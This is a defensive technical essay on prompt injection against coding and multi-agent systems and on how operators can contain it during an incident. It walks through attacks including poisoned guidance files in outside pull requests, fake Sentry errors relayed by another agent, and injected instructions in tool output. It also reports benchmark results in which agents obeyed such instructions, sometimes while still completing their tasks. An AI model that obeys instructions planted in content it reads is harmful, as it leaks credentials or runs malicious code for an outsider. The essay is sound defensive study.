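Coding agents look in each project for a file of standing guidance, such as how to run the tests or what style the maintainers prefer. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, and other agents read AGENTS.md. Maintainers normally write these files, so the software treats them as coming from the operator and gives them more authority than the text of an issue.

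Isbarov and colleagues examined attacks in which an outsider opens a pull request that adds or changes the guidance file. To review the pull request, the workflow copies the project onto the runner with the proposed change applied. The agent then loads the outsider's version of the file as guidance before it begins the review. This lets the outsider instruct the agent that reviews their pull request, even though no maintainer has accepted the change. Because the agent loads the file as guidance, several models that ignored an injected instruction in the text of a pull request followed a similar one in a configuration file. Isbarov and colleagues reproduced two of these attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, so the problem is not limited to GitHub.

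An operator has to treat CLAUDE.md on the project's main branch and CLAUDE.md in an outside pull request as separate channels because different people control their content. Only people who can merge changes can write to the main-branch version, but the outside contributor can also write to the version in the pull request. Classifying channels by file name misses this difference, since the name, the location and the software that loads the file are the same in both cases.

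A maintainer has approved everything on the main branch, but approval only makes text trustworthy to the extent that the maintainer saw and understood it. A file copied from a stranger can still contain the stranger's instructions. Isbarov and colleagues describe earlier attacks on programmers' own machines, in which a project had already adopted a poisoned guidance file from a template or a public collection. One of these attacks, known as the Rules File Backdoor, hid the instructions from human reviewers. In another study they cite, AIShellJack, poisoned files led GitHub Copilot and Cursor to run malicious commands in up to 84% of cases.

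### Messages between agents

When several agents share a task, much of what each one reads comes from the others. These messages never cross the organisation's boundary, so a filter on incoming email or web traffic will not inspect them. Whether they are trustworthy depends on what the sending agent has read.

One example in Tenet's demonstration used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites using Sentry publish an identifier so that visitors' browsers can send reports. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes how Tenet, in research released before DEF CON, used such an identifier to submit fake errors that led coding agents to run commands. In August Tenet added a second agent to the chain, Sentry's own Seer, which analyses errors. Seer read the fake report and returned the attacker's proposed "resolution" as its own finding. The coding agent trusted the finding and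 ran a malicious package. Because the attacker's suggestion reached the coding agent as Seer's finding, the message need not have contained anything that looked like outside text.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured injection by route in a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. One agent retrieves company filings, others run calculations, analyse data, check regulatory compliance and write the output, and an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results. They devised 14 attacks and tried each with 50 different texts. An attempt succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

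Attacks through tool outputs, including retrieved documents, succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for attacks through messages between agents and 28% for attempts to manipulate how the orchestrator coordinates other agents. Attacks typed by the user succeeded least often, at 19%. The most successful single attack, at 48%, was a poisoned document aimed at the retrieval agent.

These percentages are high partly because Paul and Nandy ran every attack on three models and reported the highest of the three rates. Any single model may not have performed as badly as the averages suggest. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, were also old. The order of the routes is more interesting than the percentages, but it comes from one system, and the texts differed from route to route, so another design could easily produce a different order.

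The 31% may measure only the second step of an attack. Paul and Nandy describe the most successful attack in this group as one in which an already compromised agent puts instructions in its reply. If the figure counts only attempts made after that first compromise, an outsider has to compromise the sending agent first and then the receiving one. If the two steps were independent, with success rates of 43% and 31%, the whole attack would work about 13% of the time. That is still high for an agent that no outsider can contact.

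Paul and Nandy then had each agent sign its messages cryptographically and attach a record of where the content came from. The success rate of attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. A signature can stop someone from forging a message, but it is less clear how it would stop a genuine agent from passing on what it has read. Seer did send the finding that misled the coding agent, so a signature on it would have been valid. The record of origin could help more if it names the outside report as well as the agents that handled it, and if the receiving software uses it to limit what the message can lead to.

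### INFUSE and the range of surfaces

Each of these cases involves one or two routes. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark meant to cover all the surfaces that a command-line agent is likely to read. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and 56 attacks, whose aims range from stealing a key to adding a malicious package. The agent runs real commands in an isolated container, and the test software records everything the agent reads.

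Nguyen and colleagues list where an attacker can plant text and, separately, how the agent comes across it. The first list contains file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. The second has 12 kinds of surface. Five are static, meaning the text is there before the agent starts: two kinds of file reading, configuration files, repository information, and other metadata such as file permissions. The other seven produce text while the agent works: terminal output, logs, error messages, network requests, files the agent generates, and the output from building and from running a container.

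Keeping two lists is useful because text does not always stay on the surface where its author put it. For example, an instruction planted in a source file may reach the agent in an error message that quotes the faulty line. Files that the agent has generated are listed because they can contain a stranger's text, which the agent may then read again. Network requests can also send data out, but they are on the list for the same reason that web browsing counted as both kinds of channel above.

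For each attack, the test software picks a surface that the agent is already likely to read for the task and puts the instruction there, usually at the end. Nguyen and colleagues ran each compatible pair of task and attack once per model, giving 26,220 runs without defences across 19 models. A language model judged that the agent had acted on the instruction in 19.6% of runs, averaged across models. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as a changed credential, gave 15.4%. The judge may have been too lenient, because in a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 runs they had marked as compliant.

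The main results compare models, tasks and types of harm, but do not rank the surfaces. Injection success rates ranged from 4.6% in an image-processing task to 51.6% in a technical-writing task. However, tasks differ in many ways besides what the agent reads, and some models did not run all of them, so this gap does not measure the relative danger of documents and images. INFUSE does show that injections planted across this range of working material can succeed, including in places where an operator would not expect instructions.

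The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. In the main tests, the agent did everything through a single tool that runs shell commands. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which give the model a set of more structured tools, only 102 worked again.

A completed task is poor evidence that the model ignored injected instructions. GPT-5 acted on injected instructions in 26.3% of its runs but completed the user's task in 94.3% of them. It often treated the injected instruction as a step the task required and carried out both. Checking only whether the task was completed would have missed most of these attacks.

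Nguyen and colleagues also tried labelling each piece of text with the surface it came from and adding a reminder to ignore instructions in untrusted data. This cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 25.7% on a set of tasks chosen because attacks on them usually worked. But a label such as "file content", like a file name, would be the same whether the maintainer or a stranger wrote the file.

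### The list to make before an incident

An operator who suspects an injection must quickly find out where it came from and which agents have read it. That requires a list of channels showing who can write to each one and which agents read it. Suppose the small project with the issue sorter has since added an agent that reviews pull requests and another that watches its website. Part of its list might look like this.

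| Channel | Who could have written the content | Agent that reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | Issue sorter |
| Guidance file on the main branch | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they merged | Issue sorter, reviewer |
| Guidance file in a pull request | The contributor | Reviewer |
| Issue sorter's summary of a bug | Anyone who can open an issue, by way of the sorter | Reviewer |
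| Reviewer's saved notes | Contributors to every pull request it has reviewed | Reviewer |
| Request details in the firewall log | Anyone who can visit the website | Website agent |

The easiest way to compile the list is to start from each agent and work backwards. The operator reviews a record of everything that entered the agent's context during a few ordinary runs and traces each piece to the people who could have written or changed it. Starting from the public forms would find the issues but probably miss the firewall log. As a check, the operator can submit a harmless, unusual phrase through each public form and search the agents' records for it. If the phrase turns up in the context of an agent that is not on the list, the list is missing a channel.

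Tenet recommends a similar audit of every tool connected to an agent, covering what the tool can do and how an outsider could influence the data it returns. It also advises treating everything an agent reads as untrusted. That is a sensible rule for designing a workflow, because the designer doesn't have to guess correctly about every author. Maintainers still need the list during an incident, because the rule doesn't help them choose what to close. If a strange instruction appears in the reviewer's context, they need to know that it could have come from a pull request, the issue sorter or the reviewer's own notes, and that closing the public issue form would deal with only one of these.

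Once the maintainers have identified a hostile account, they also need the list to show every channel its owner could write to, including the firewall log, which does not record GitHub usernames. They have to update the list whenever someone connects a new tool or lets one agent read another's output, since either change can expose another agent to a stranger's text without changing anything the stranger can see.

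## What it means to contain a content channel during an incident

Channel containment means closing, narrowing or quarantining a content channel because an operator suspects or has confirmed an injection. It removes the first condition for a hijacking, which is that the attacker's text reaches the agent. Incident-response documents seldom use the phrase and instead refer to quarantining a data source, filtering retrieved documents or disabling a connector. They also use "containment" for measures that leave the channel open, such as revoking the agent's credentials. These measures stop different things, so an operator has to know before an incident what each one stops.

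### Forms of channel containment

Suppose the maintainers of the issue sorter notice a strange comment from their agent and trace it to an instruction in one issue. They have at least five ways to keep such text away from the agent, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What the maintainers do | Outside text that can still reach the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine one item | Withhold the hostile issue | Every other issue, including copies of the instruction |
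| Block one author | Withhold everything from that account | Text from all other accounts |
| Limit who may trigger the workflow | Start runs only for project members | Strangers' text in any issue a member asks about |
| Pause a source or connector | Stop sending the agent issues and comments | Text from other sources, such as web pages |
| Stop all outside input | Give the agent only text that maintainers wrote | Outside text that the agent saved earlier |

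Quarantining the issue disrupts almost nothing and preserves it as evidence, but the maintainers have to find every copy. If a nightly job has already put the issue into a database, any agent that queries the database can still read it. Blocking the author also covers hostile issues that nobody has found yet, at least until the attacker registers another account.

Limiting who may trigger the workflow doesn't withhold any text from the agent. It works against a stranger whose own post would start the agent, so running only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tried. It does much less against indirect triggering, because a maintainer, who is allowed to trigger the workflow, starts the agent.

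Pausing the source makes sense when the maintainers know that something hostile came through the issue tracker but don't know which issue contained it. New issues still accumulate during the pause, and an agent that later works through the backlog will read whatever the attacker posted in that time.

Stopping all outside input is the most reliable measure and the most disruptive, because it ends the issue sorter's job completely. An operator can also narrow a channel, for example with a filter or a program that passes on only certain fields. This keeps some of the agent's work going but lets some outside text through.

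### Measures that leave the channel open

Capability restriction means removing tools, permissions or credentials from an agent, regardless of what it reads. It removes the third condition, that the agent has something worth misusing. The agent still reads the hostile issue and may still obey it, but the token is gone or the tool is blocked. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plans for controlling what employees and agents can access, including "containments" that revoke some or all of an actor's access when the system detects a risk. The actor can lift some of these by passing a check, while others stay until the security team has investigated. Despite their name, these containments restrict capabilities and do not close any content channel.

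Blocking an exit channel removes the fourth condition, which stops theft but not sabotage.

Shutting the agent down stops everything it might do next, including its useful work. It doesn't cancel a token that the attacker already has or protect a second agent that reads the same issues. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, a system that watches the agent from within the operating system and terminates only the offending subprocess. The agent can then make a new plan and carry on. It presumably still has the injected text in its context, so this approach depends on Argus catching the next attempt too.

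None of these measures affects the second condition, the model's compliance. Switching to a more resistant model during an incident would not reliably prevent compliance either.

The timing of a capability restriction matters as much as its extent. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies a "fence", which revokes tools as soon as an agent reads untrusted content. In one example, an agent loses its ability to send messages only after it has read an email and then a secret, so an instruction in the email can make it send the secret first. Dongol proves that if the fence takes effect no later than the first untrusted read, covers every tool an injection could call and never lifts, injections reveal nothing that the agent's ordinary task would not. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the agent's plan was fixed before it read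 anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover an issue sorter that chooses each step as it goes. But the example applies to any responder who revokes a token after seeing something odd in a run, because that run could already have used the token.

### When a channel is fully closed

The strictest standard for a closed channel is noninterference, a concept that computer security researchers have used since 1982. A channel meets this standard if the agent's behaviour stays the same no matter what the attacker writes in the channel.

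Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, adapt the idea to language-model agents. They write the agent as

Agent(*s*, *u*, *o*, *π*; *ρ*) = *M*(*D*(*s*, *u*, *o*, *π*); *ρ*)

Here *s* is the system's standing instruction, *u* is the user's request, *o* is the untrusted content and *π* is the operator's policy. *M* is the model, *ρ* is its randomness, and *D* is the defence, which may redact, relabel, filter or reject the content before the model reads it. Strict noninterference means that for any two texts *o* and *o*′ the attacker might write, the agent produces the same outputs with the same probabilities. The simplest way to achieve this is for *D* to discard *o*.

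Alpay and Alpay's own definition is more lenient, because a useful agent has to use some of what it reads. *L*(*o*) stands for the part of the content that the policy allows the agent to use, and Bad(*Y*) equals 1 if the output *Y* breaks the policy, for instance by revealing a secret. An agent meets the definition if, for every practical attacker *A*,

|Pr[Bad(*Y*) = 1 given *O* = *A*(*s*, *u*, *π*)] − Pr[Bad(*Y*) = 1 given *O* = *O*₀]| ≤ *ε*, whenever *L*(*O*) = *L*(*O*₀)

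*O* is the content the attacker supplies, and *O*₀ is harmless content with the same permitted part. For example, adding a hostile instruction to a bug report must not change the chance of a policy violation by more than *ε*. The condition becomes the strict version when *ε* is zero, *L* permits nothing, and the condition applies to every feature of the output.

Under the strict version of containment, the operator has to switch off the trigger as well as withhold the issue's text. If the issue still starts a run, the stranger who opened it still decides when the agent works and what the operator pays.

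To test defences, Alpay and Alpay needed something easier to check. They planted a known string in the untrusted content, such as another customer's password or the name of a forbidden action, and recorded whether the string was still there when the text reached the model. They call the channel closed if

*C*(*x*, *D*) = 1, which holds when *F*(*D*(*s*, *u*, *o*, *π*)) is empty

where *x* is the task and *F* picks out the forbidden strings in a text. Delimiters and warnings always score 0 here because they leave the string in place. The overall risk then splits into two parts:

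*R* = *q* × *p*(open) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(closed)

*q* is the share of attacks in which the defence leaves the channel open, and the two *p* values are the chances of a violation when the channel is open and when it is closed.

The experiment ran 48 attacks against each defence, using two small Qwen models. With no defence, 18 attacks succeeded. With delimiters, 21 did, although a difference of three means little at this scale. A filter that looked for suspicious lines closed the channel in 26 of the 48 attacks and left it open in 22 (*q* = 22/48). Two of those 22 attacks succeeded (*p*(open) = 2/22), and none succeeded through a closed channel, so the overall risk was 2/48, or about 4%. A combination of defences closed the channel every time, and no attack succeeded.

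The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so these success rates are weak evidence about current models. The combined defence's perfect score is also easy to explain, because it redacted strings that looked like the planted secrets. A responder facing an unfamiliar instruction cannot write such a rule. Pausing the source closes the channel even if the responder can't recognise the hostile text.

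Noninterference is a reasonable target for a channel that an operator has shut in an emergency, but an agent that has to work cannot meet it. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times, which fails noninterference because it must respond to what strangers write. He proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent passes if an injection makes it reveal only what the reference agent could also have revealed.

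A companion paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), applies the same comparison to actions. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email. The agent fails if it obeys an instruction in the invoice to make an extra payment or to delete the email afterwards, because no invoice could make the reference agent do either. It passes if it obeys an instruction to change the payee to the attacker, because the attacker could have written that name in the payee field. This may be a fair way to judge the agent, but an agent that passes can still send the money to the attacker.

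*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) offers another relaxed standard, under which a decision may depend on the task-relevant part of untrusted content but not on hostile additions to it. Somebody then has to decide which part is relevant, and attackers often try to confuse that decision.

Dongol points out that an agent that does nothing passes his test for leaks. Such an agent also satisfies strict noninterference. An operator therefore has to check separately how much of its job the agent can still do under a containment measure.

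### A playbook with three branches

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample playbook for prompt injection arriving through several channels. The playbook is machine-readable, so security software can run parts of it. The coalition is a project of the standards body OASIS Open.

The playbook starts with a program that searches the user's input, the retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for "known adversarial templates". If the program finds none, the playbook ends. Otherwise, the next step depends on where the program found them.

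When the injection is in the user's input, the operator temporarily suspends that user's session and a person reviews the prompt history. This works well for direct injection, where the user is the attacker, but less well when the user has pasted a snippet from a hostile website, because the operator is then suspending the victim.

When the injection is in web content, the operator validates the retrieved documents more strictly, reranks them or removes content from them. Removal keeps the hostile text away from the model, but ranking a document lower only makes the software less likely to retrieve it, so the text can still reach the model through that channel.

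The playbook labels this branch "remediation" and the other two "containment". However, a table in the same framework lists quarantining data sources and validating retrieval results as containment for systems that retrieve documents. Containment is the better label, because filtering a document stops further harm without repairing anything. Under the "remediation" label, a team that contains first and remediates later could leave a hostile page in circulation during containment.

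When the injection is in the agent's configuration, the operator takes the whole agent offline for a security review. This is sensible if someone has altered the settings that govern every run, but excessive for a guidance file in an outsider's pull request, which affects only the review of that pull request. If the operator automated this response, anyone who can open a pull request could switch off the reviewer by including a phrase that the scanner recognises.

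All three branches end with an alert to the security team and an entry in the incident log. None has a step for firewall logs or messages from other agents. They also don't include revoking credentials, although the framework mentions revoking leaked keys elsewhere, or checking what the agent did before the scan found anything. An operator would have to add these steps.

The playbook's reliance on known templates is a bigger weakness. Fendley and colleagues revised their attack text after each failure, and a new wording would not match a list of old ones. The playbook would then end at its first decision while the attack continued. It works best when someone has identified a hostile text and wants to find other copies.

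### Runbooks that start with the agent's access

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives a runbook in nearly the opposite order. When a team suspects a compromise, it revokes the agent's credentials, blocks outgoing network traffic, freezes queues and takes snapshots of the sandboxes, the isolated environments where the agent runs its tools. Later, while looking for the root cause, the team determines how the attack got in and closes that route.

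Revoking credentials removes the third condition for a hijacking, and blocking outgoing traffic removes the fourth. The snapshots preserve evidence but don't help with containment. Freezing queues comes closest to containing the channel, provided the team freezes the queue of incoming work as well as any queue of outgoing actions.

These steps come first because responders can take them before finding the hostile issue, which they would have to do to quarantine it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the same first steps for an attack that lies dormant until triggered, because they work even while the trigger and the location of the hostile component remain unknown.

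The two orders also start from different discoveries. The coalition's playbook begins when a scanner finds hostile text, so the team knows the channel immediately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's begins with an effect, such as leaked data or an unauthorised action, whose cause may take hours to find. For the issue sorter, the maintainers should probably revoke the token first in either case. It is long-lived and works in every repository, revoking it is quick, and an attacker who already has it can use it even after the issue channel is closed. The maintainers can then pause the issues while they investigate.

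Dehghantanha and Homayoun also describe a milder response for less certain cases. The team keeps the agent running but makes it simulate its actions or requires a person to approve each one, and saves the session for investigation. The agent continues to read hostile text, so the team can observe the attack, but the first two conditions remain in place.

Microsoft published a playbook in March 2026 that covers a longer period, starting well before the incident. Its five steps are to find out which AI tools employees use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and maintain oversight afterwards. In its example, a finance analyst receives an email with a link to a genuine news article. The attacker has added an instruction to the end of the web address, after a # sign. Browsers don't send the text after this sign to the website. When the analyst asks an AI tool to summarise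 the article, the tool puts the full address into the prompt, and the summary is slanted.

In the response step, investigators use audit logs to connect the summary with the web address and the files involved, then block the tool or adjust its permissions. Blocking the tool shuts the agent down. Adjusting permissions limits what it could reach next time, but would not have prevented this harm, because the tool needed no special access to write a bad summary. Only input sanitisation, which strips the hidden part of the address, acts on the channel, and Microsoft's playbook lists it under monitoring rather than response.

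The example also shows how an operator could close the wrong channel. Blocking the news site would not stop the attack, because the sender of the email wrote the hostile text and could do the same with a link to any other site.

### Finding the channel to close

To trace a bad action to its source, responders need a record of what the agent read before it acted. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the time, the user or machine responsible, the full prompt and output, the model version, every retrieved document and every tool call. It also recommends an identifier that links the records of one run across services. With these, the maintainers can start from the comment that leaked the token, find the run that posted it, and read everything that entered the context before the agent opened the token file. They need the original output because a model may answer differently when rerun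 on the same input.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping append-only logs outside the agent's environment, where neither the agent nor its tools can alter them. Responders should also copy the evidence before they contain anything, because resetting an agent's memory or deleting a malicious email can destroy the only record of how the attack worked.

Many applications record much less. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) studies how to find the "compromise entry point", the place in the program where hostile content first came in. Agent logs usually record broad steps, such as planning or searching a knowledge base, but not the individual function calls that carried them out. In one example, an AI research assistant produced a report with false information. An analyst could use its log to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, so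 the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the log let the analyst eliminate only 377 of the program's 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside data, and checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

Their tool, Origin, uses the program's source code to trace how data moves between variables. It then groups the program's functions by what they do, such as reading outside sources, recalling stored data or assembling the prompt. Developers first have to label a few functions, between 2.4% and 8.9% of them in the programs tested. The analyst then makes two queries. In the first, the analyst asks, for example, whether data from outside sources flows into the prompt and from there into an action. In the second, the analyst picks a starting point and an end point from the answer, and Origin returns the path between them.

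Cai and colleagues tried this on eight attacks against five open-source applications and found the correct entry point each time. Five attacks took two queries each. The other three took four because the attacker planted the content in one session and it did damage in a later one. The first query reduced the material to inspect by 64% to 94%. In one case, a hostile GitHub issue had misled SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs, and the analyst had to consider less than a tenth of the full data-flow graph to reach the call that fetched the issue. Cai and colleagues also gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct entry point, so they only had to confirm the path to the damage. Two failed on all eight attacks, and the third succeeded on one.

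This is a good result on a small set of attacks. The only experiment with recruited participants concerned labelling functions, so it isn't clear how fast an incident responder who had never seen the tool would be. Origin is also designed for programs whose code fixes the order of the steps. When the model instead chooses each step in a loop, the source code doesn't show which tool brought in the hostile text. Origin still worked on SWE-agent, which contains such a loop, because the issue entered before the loop began and the damage came after it.

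Finding where hostile text entered identifies the channel but not necessarily the item that contained it. For example, a responder may trace the text to the call that fetches GitHub issues, but needs a log of what that call fetched to know which issue it came from. With that log, the maintainers can quarantine a single issue. Otherwise, they may have to pause the whole source, and they learn only where to add logging for next time.

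### Incident response inside the agent's loop

A person who reads logs afterwards will usually be slower than the agent. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) moves detection, containment and recovery into the agent's own loop. The operator writes rules in near-ordinary English, each specifying the tool that activates it, what counts as an incident, and the steps to take in response. After each use of that tool, the agent inspects its environment and decides whether an incident has happened. If so, it follows the steps, abandons the original task, and then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

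Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on a coding agent, an agent acting in a simulated home, and a web-browsing agent, all running on GPT-5. They gave each agent risky tasks from existing benchmarks, counted those that led to an incident, and judged by hand whether AIR had dealt with it. Detection rates exceeded 90% for all three agents.

The browser tasks are the closest to prompt injection, since they include phishing emails and misleading text on web pages. They produced 47 incidents. AIR detected 44 and repaired 43, and in 43 cases it also wrote a rule that kept the same incident from recurring. It raised no false alarms on 35 safe browser tasks, but this was a weak test because the agent completed only eight of them, with or without AIR.

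When the browser agent had to work out its own response instead of following the written steps, the repair rate fell from 98% to 77%. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran the same 100 coding tasks three times while AIR added and refined its rules. Incidents fell from 54 in the first run to six in the second and none in the third. Because the tasks were the same each time, this shows that AIR can stop repeat incidents, but it is weaker evidence that AIR would stop a new attack.

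| Agent | Time to detect (seconds) | Time to contain and repair (seconds) | Time to write a new rule (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Simulated home | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Web browser | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

Most of AIR's responses undo or block an action and don't change the content channel. The exception is the rule for phishing emails, which makes the agent close the message and delete it from the inbox. This quarantines one item, but an operator who wants to keep the message as evidence should have the agent move it somewhere safe instead.

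AIR acts only after a tool has run, when some harm is already permanent. In 25 of the coding incidents, the agent had posted sensitive files online. AIR detected all 25 but could repair none. It would likewise be unable to undo the leak of a token, and would help mainly by raising the alarm in seconds.

Another difficulty is that the agent judges itself. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. In the coding tests, the risky instruction was given openly as the task, so the tests do not show how often AIR would detect an incident if an injected instruction included a claim that nothing was wrong. A separate model that never reads the hostile text would be a safer judge, but it would have less information.

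### How delay widens the investigation

Suppose the issue sorter reads 40 items an hour, one in each run, and the maintainers pause the issue channel six hours after the first hostile item arrived. The agent could have read a hostile item in any of the 240 runs it completed in that time, so all of them need review. The project's two maintainers set up the agent because they were short of time, and at five minutes per run, the review would take 20 hours of work.

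The number of runs to review is the reading rate multiplied by the delay, which is the time taken to notice the attack plus the time taken to close the channel. If the maintainers took five and a half hours to notice and half an hour to find the right setting, rehearsing the procedure until it takes five minutes would leave about 17 fewer runs to review. Noticing after one hour would leave 180 fewer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend measuring the time to contain in regular drills, but a drill that begins with "you have just discovered an injection" leaves out the time taken to notice, which matters most here.

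A check inside the agent's loop could make that part much shorter. At 40 items an hour, the agent starts a new one every 90 seconds. AIR took about 38 seconds on average to detect and repair a browser incident, so at that speed it would finish before the next item. The maintainers might then have only one run to review, if one of their rules described the incident.

Good logs also shorten the list. With the full context of every run, the maintainers can search for the hostile text and everything else its author wrote, then look at those runs first. They should be slower to dismiss the rest, since the attacker may have used other accounts and wording. Checking only whether the agent labelled each issue correctly would miss runs in which it did its job but also obeyed the hostile instruction, as GPT-5 often did in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Without logs, the maintainers can't properly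 examine the 240 runs, and it is safest to assume that the attacker has every credential the agent could read.

If the first hostile issue leaked the token, the attacker may have had write access to every repository for six hours without going through the agent, so the maintainers have to check every change made with the token in that time. Revoking the token after one hour would have left them only one hour of those changes to check, even if the issue channel had stayed open for the other five.

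The maintainers also have to find out when the attack began. The six hours run from the first hostile item, which may be older than the first one they noticed, and each extra day adds 960 runs. They can also get the end of the period wrong if they chose a narrow measure. For example, if they quarantine one issue at the six-hour mark but leave the channel open, they might discover two hours later that a second account had posted the same instruction. The agent would still be reading the channel, and they would have 80 more runs to review.

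## Letting content through in a restricted form

An issue sorter cannot work while its access to issues is blocked. The maintainers can tolerate that for an afternoon, but if the investigation takes a week, they may reopen the channel before they understand the attack. An operator can instead restrict the channel, so that the agent keeps working on strangers' issues but an injected instruction has less effect. The operator can label or filter the text before the agent reads it, or have one model read the text and another take the actions.

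### Labels and filters

Labelling untrusted text takes the least work of the options, but the model still reads all of it. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, about one in four attacks worked despite the labels.

A filter inspects each item before the agent reads it and withholds or strips anything that looks like an injection. Suppose the filter detects a share *d* of hostile items, and the model obeys a hostile item that it reads with probability *p*. Each hostile item then succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

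1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

The table below sets *p* at 4%, close to the rate that TechRepublic reported for GPT-5.6 Sol against hidden instructions.

| Share of hostile items the filter detects | Chance of a success with 1 hostile item | With 20 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 56% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 8% | 55% |
| 99% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 8% |

If a filter detects 90% of hostile items, an attacker needs to submit about ten times as many for the same chance of success. This is an obstacle for someone who gives up after a few tries, but not for someone who can file 200 issues.

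A filter also withholds some honest reports. At 40 issues an hour, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would hold back nearly ten a day. Bug reports are especially hard to filter because many legitimately contain instructions, such as the commands that reproduce a crash.

The formula assumes that the items succeed or fail independently, and that the model is no more likely to obey the texts the filter misses than the ones it catches. If an attacker files the same text 20 times, the results will probably all be the same, so the formula overstates the danger. It understates the danger from an attacker who learns from failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that a fixed benchmark tests each injection exactly as written, whereas a real attacker can revise one until it works. Once the attacker has a wording that passes the filter and that the model obeys, the next item using it will probably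 succeed, whatever detection rate the filter achieved in testing.

In tests with adaptive attackers, filters and labels have repeatedly stopped far fewer attacks than fixed tests suggest. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. One of the filters, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on a small Qwen model, averaged across defences, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) tests an attacker who knows the defences and has a strong model to help, which it calls an unrealistic but useful worst case. That attacker always succeeded when there was no defence,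 99% of the time against a labelling method and 94% against a detector.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine the action. An instruction to "label this issue" specifies the action, while "deal with this issue" lets the stranger who wrote the issue suggest one. The maintainers can quickly make such an instruction more specific, but the model will still read everything the stranger wrote.

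### One model reads and another acts

Separation, unlike filtering, doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. The designer assumes that any model that reads hostile text may obey it, and limits what the model can then do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle strictly in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so the designs they recommend all restrict the agent's freedom.

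Many of these designs build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the operator's instructions, plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them.

To protect the privileged model from those results, the software can store each one as an opaque variable, which the model can refer to by name without seeing the contents. For example, the privileged model can have the software send a message to whatever address the quarantined model found. This doesn't help when the privileged model's next step depends on the result itself. For those cases, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes that the software convert the result to a restricted type, such as a number, before the privileged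 model sees it.

The maintainers could rebuild the issue sorter so that a quarantined model reads one issue and returns one label from a list of eight, and an ordinary script applies the label and posts a standard comment. A stranger can still get an issue mislabelled, but can't make the script look for a token. If each issue goes to a fresh copy of the model, a hostile issue can't affect how the sorter labels the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the map-reduce pattern. The rebuilt sorter no longer searches the code or tailors its comment to the report, so reporters get a less helpful reply.

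Other patterns leave the agent more freedom. In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. In code-then-execute, it writes a complete program, which can include branches and calls to a quarantined model.

The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. If the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, for instance, the program might read a chat channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and send a message to that address. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags against the operator's policies before each call.

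Because the privileged model writes the program before seeing any results, it needs a description of the form each tool's output will take. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) supplied these descriptions in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. On a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL still lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

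### Control-flow hijacking and outcome manipulation

Separation protects an agent's choice of actions better than it protects the results of those actions. In control-flow hijacking, injected content adds to the agent's actions or redirects them. In outcome manipulation, it leaves the planned actions in place but corrupts the values or choices the agent uses in them.

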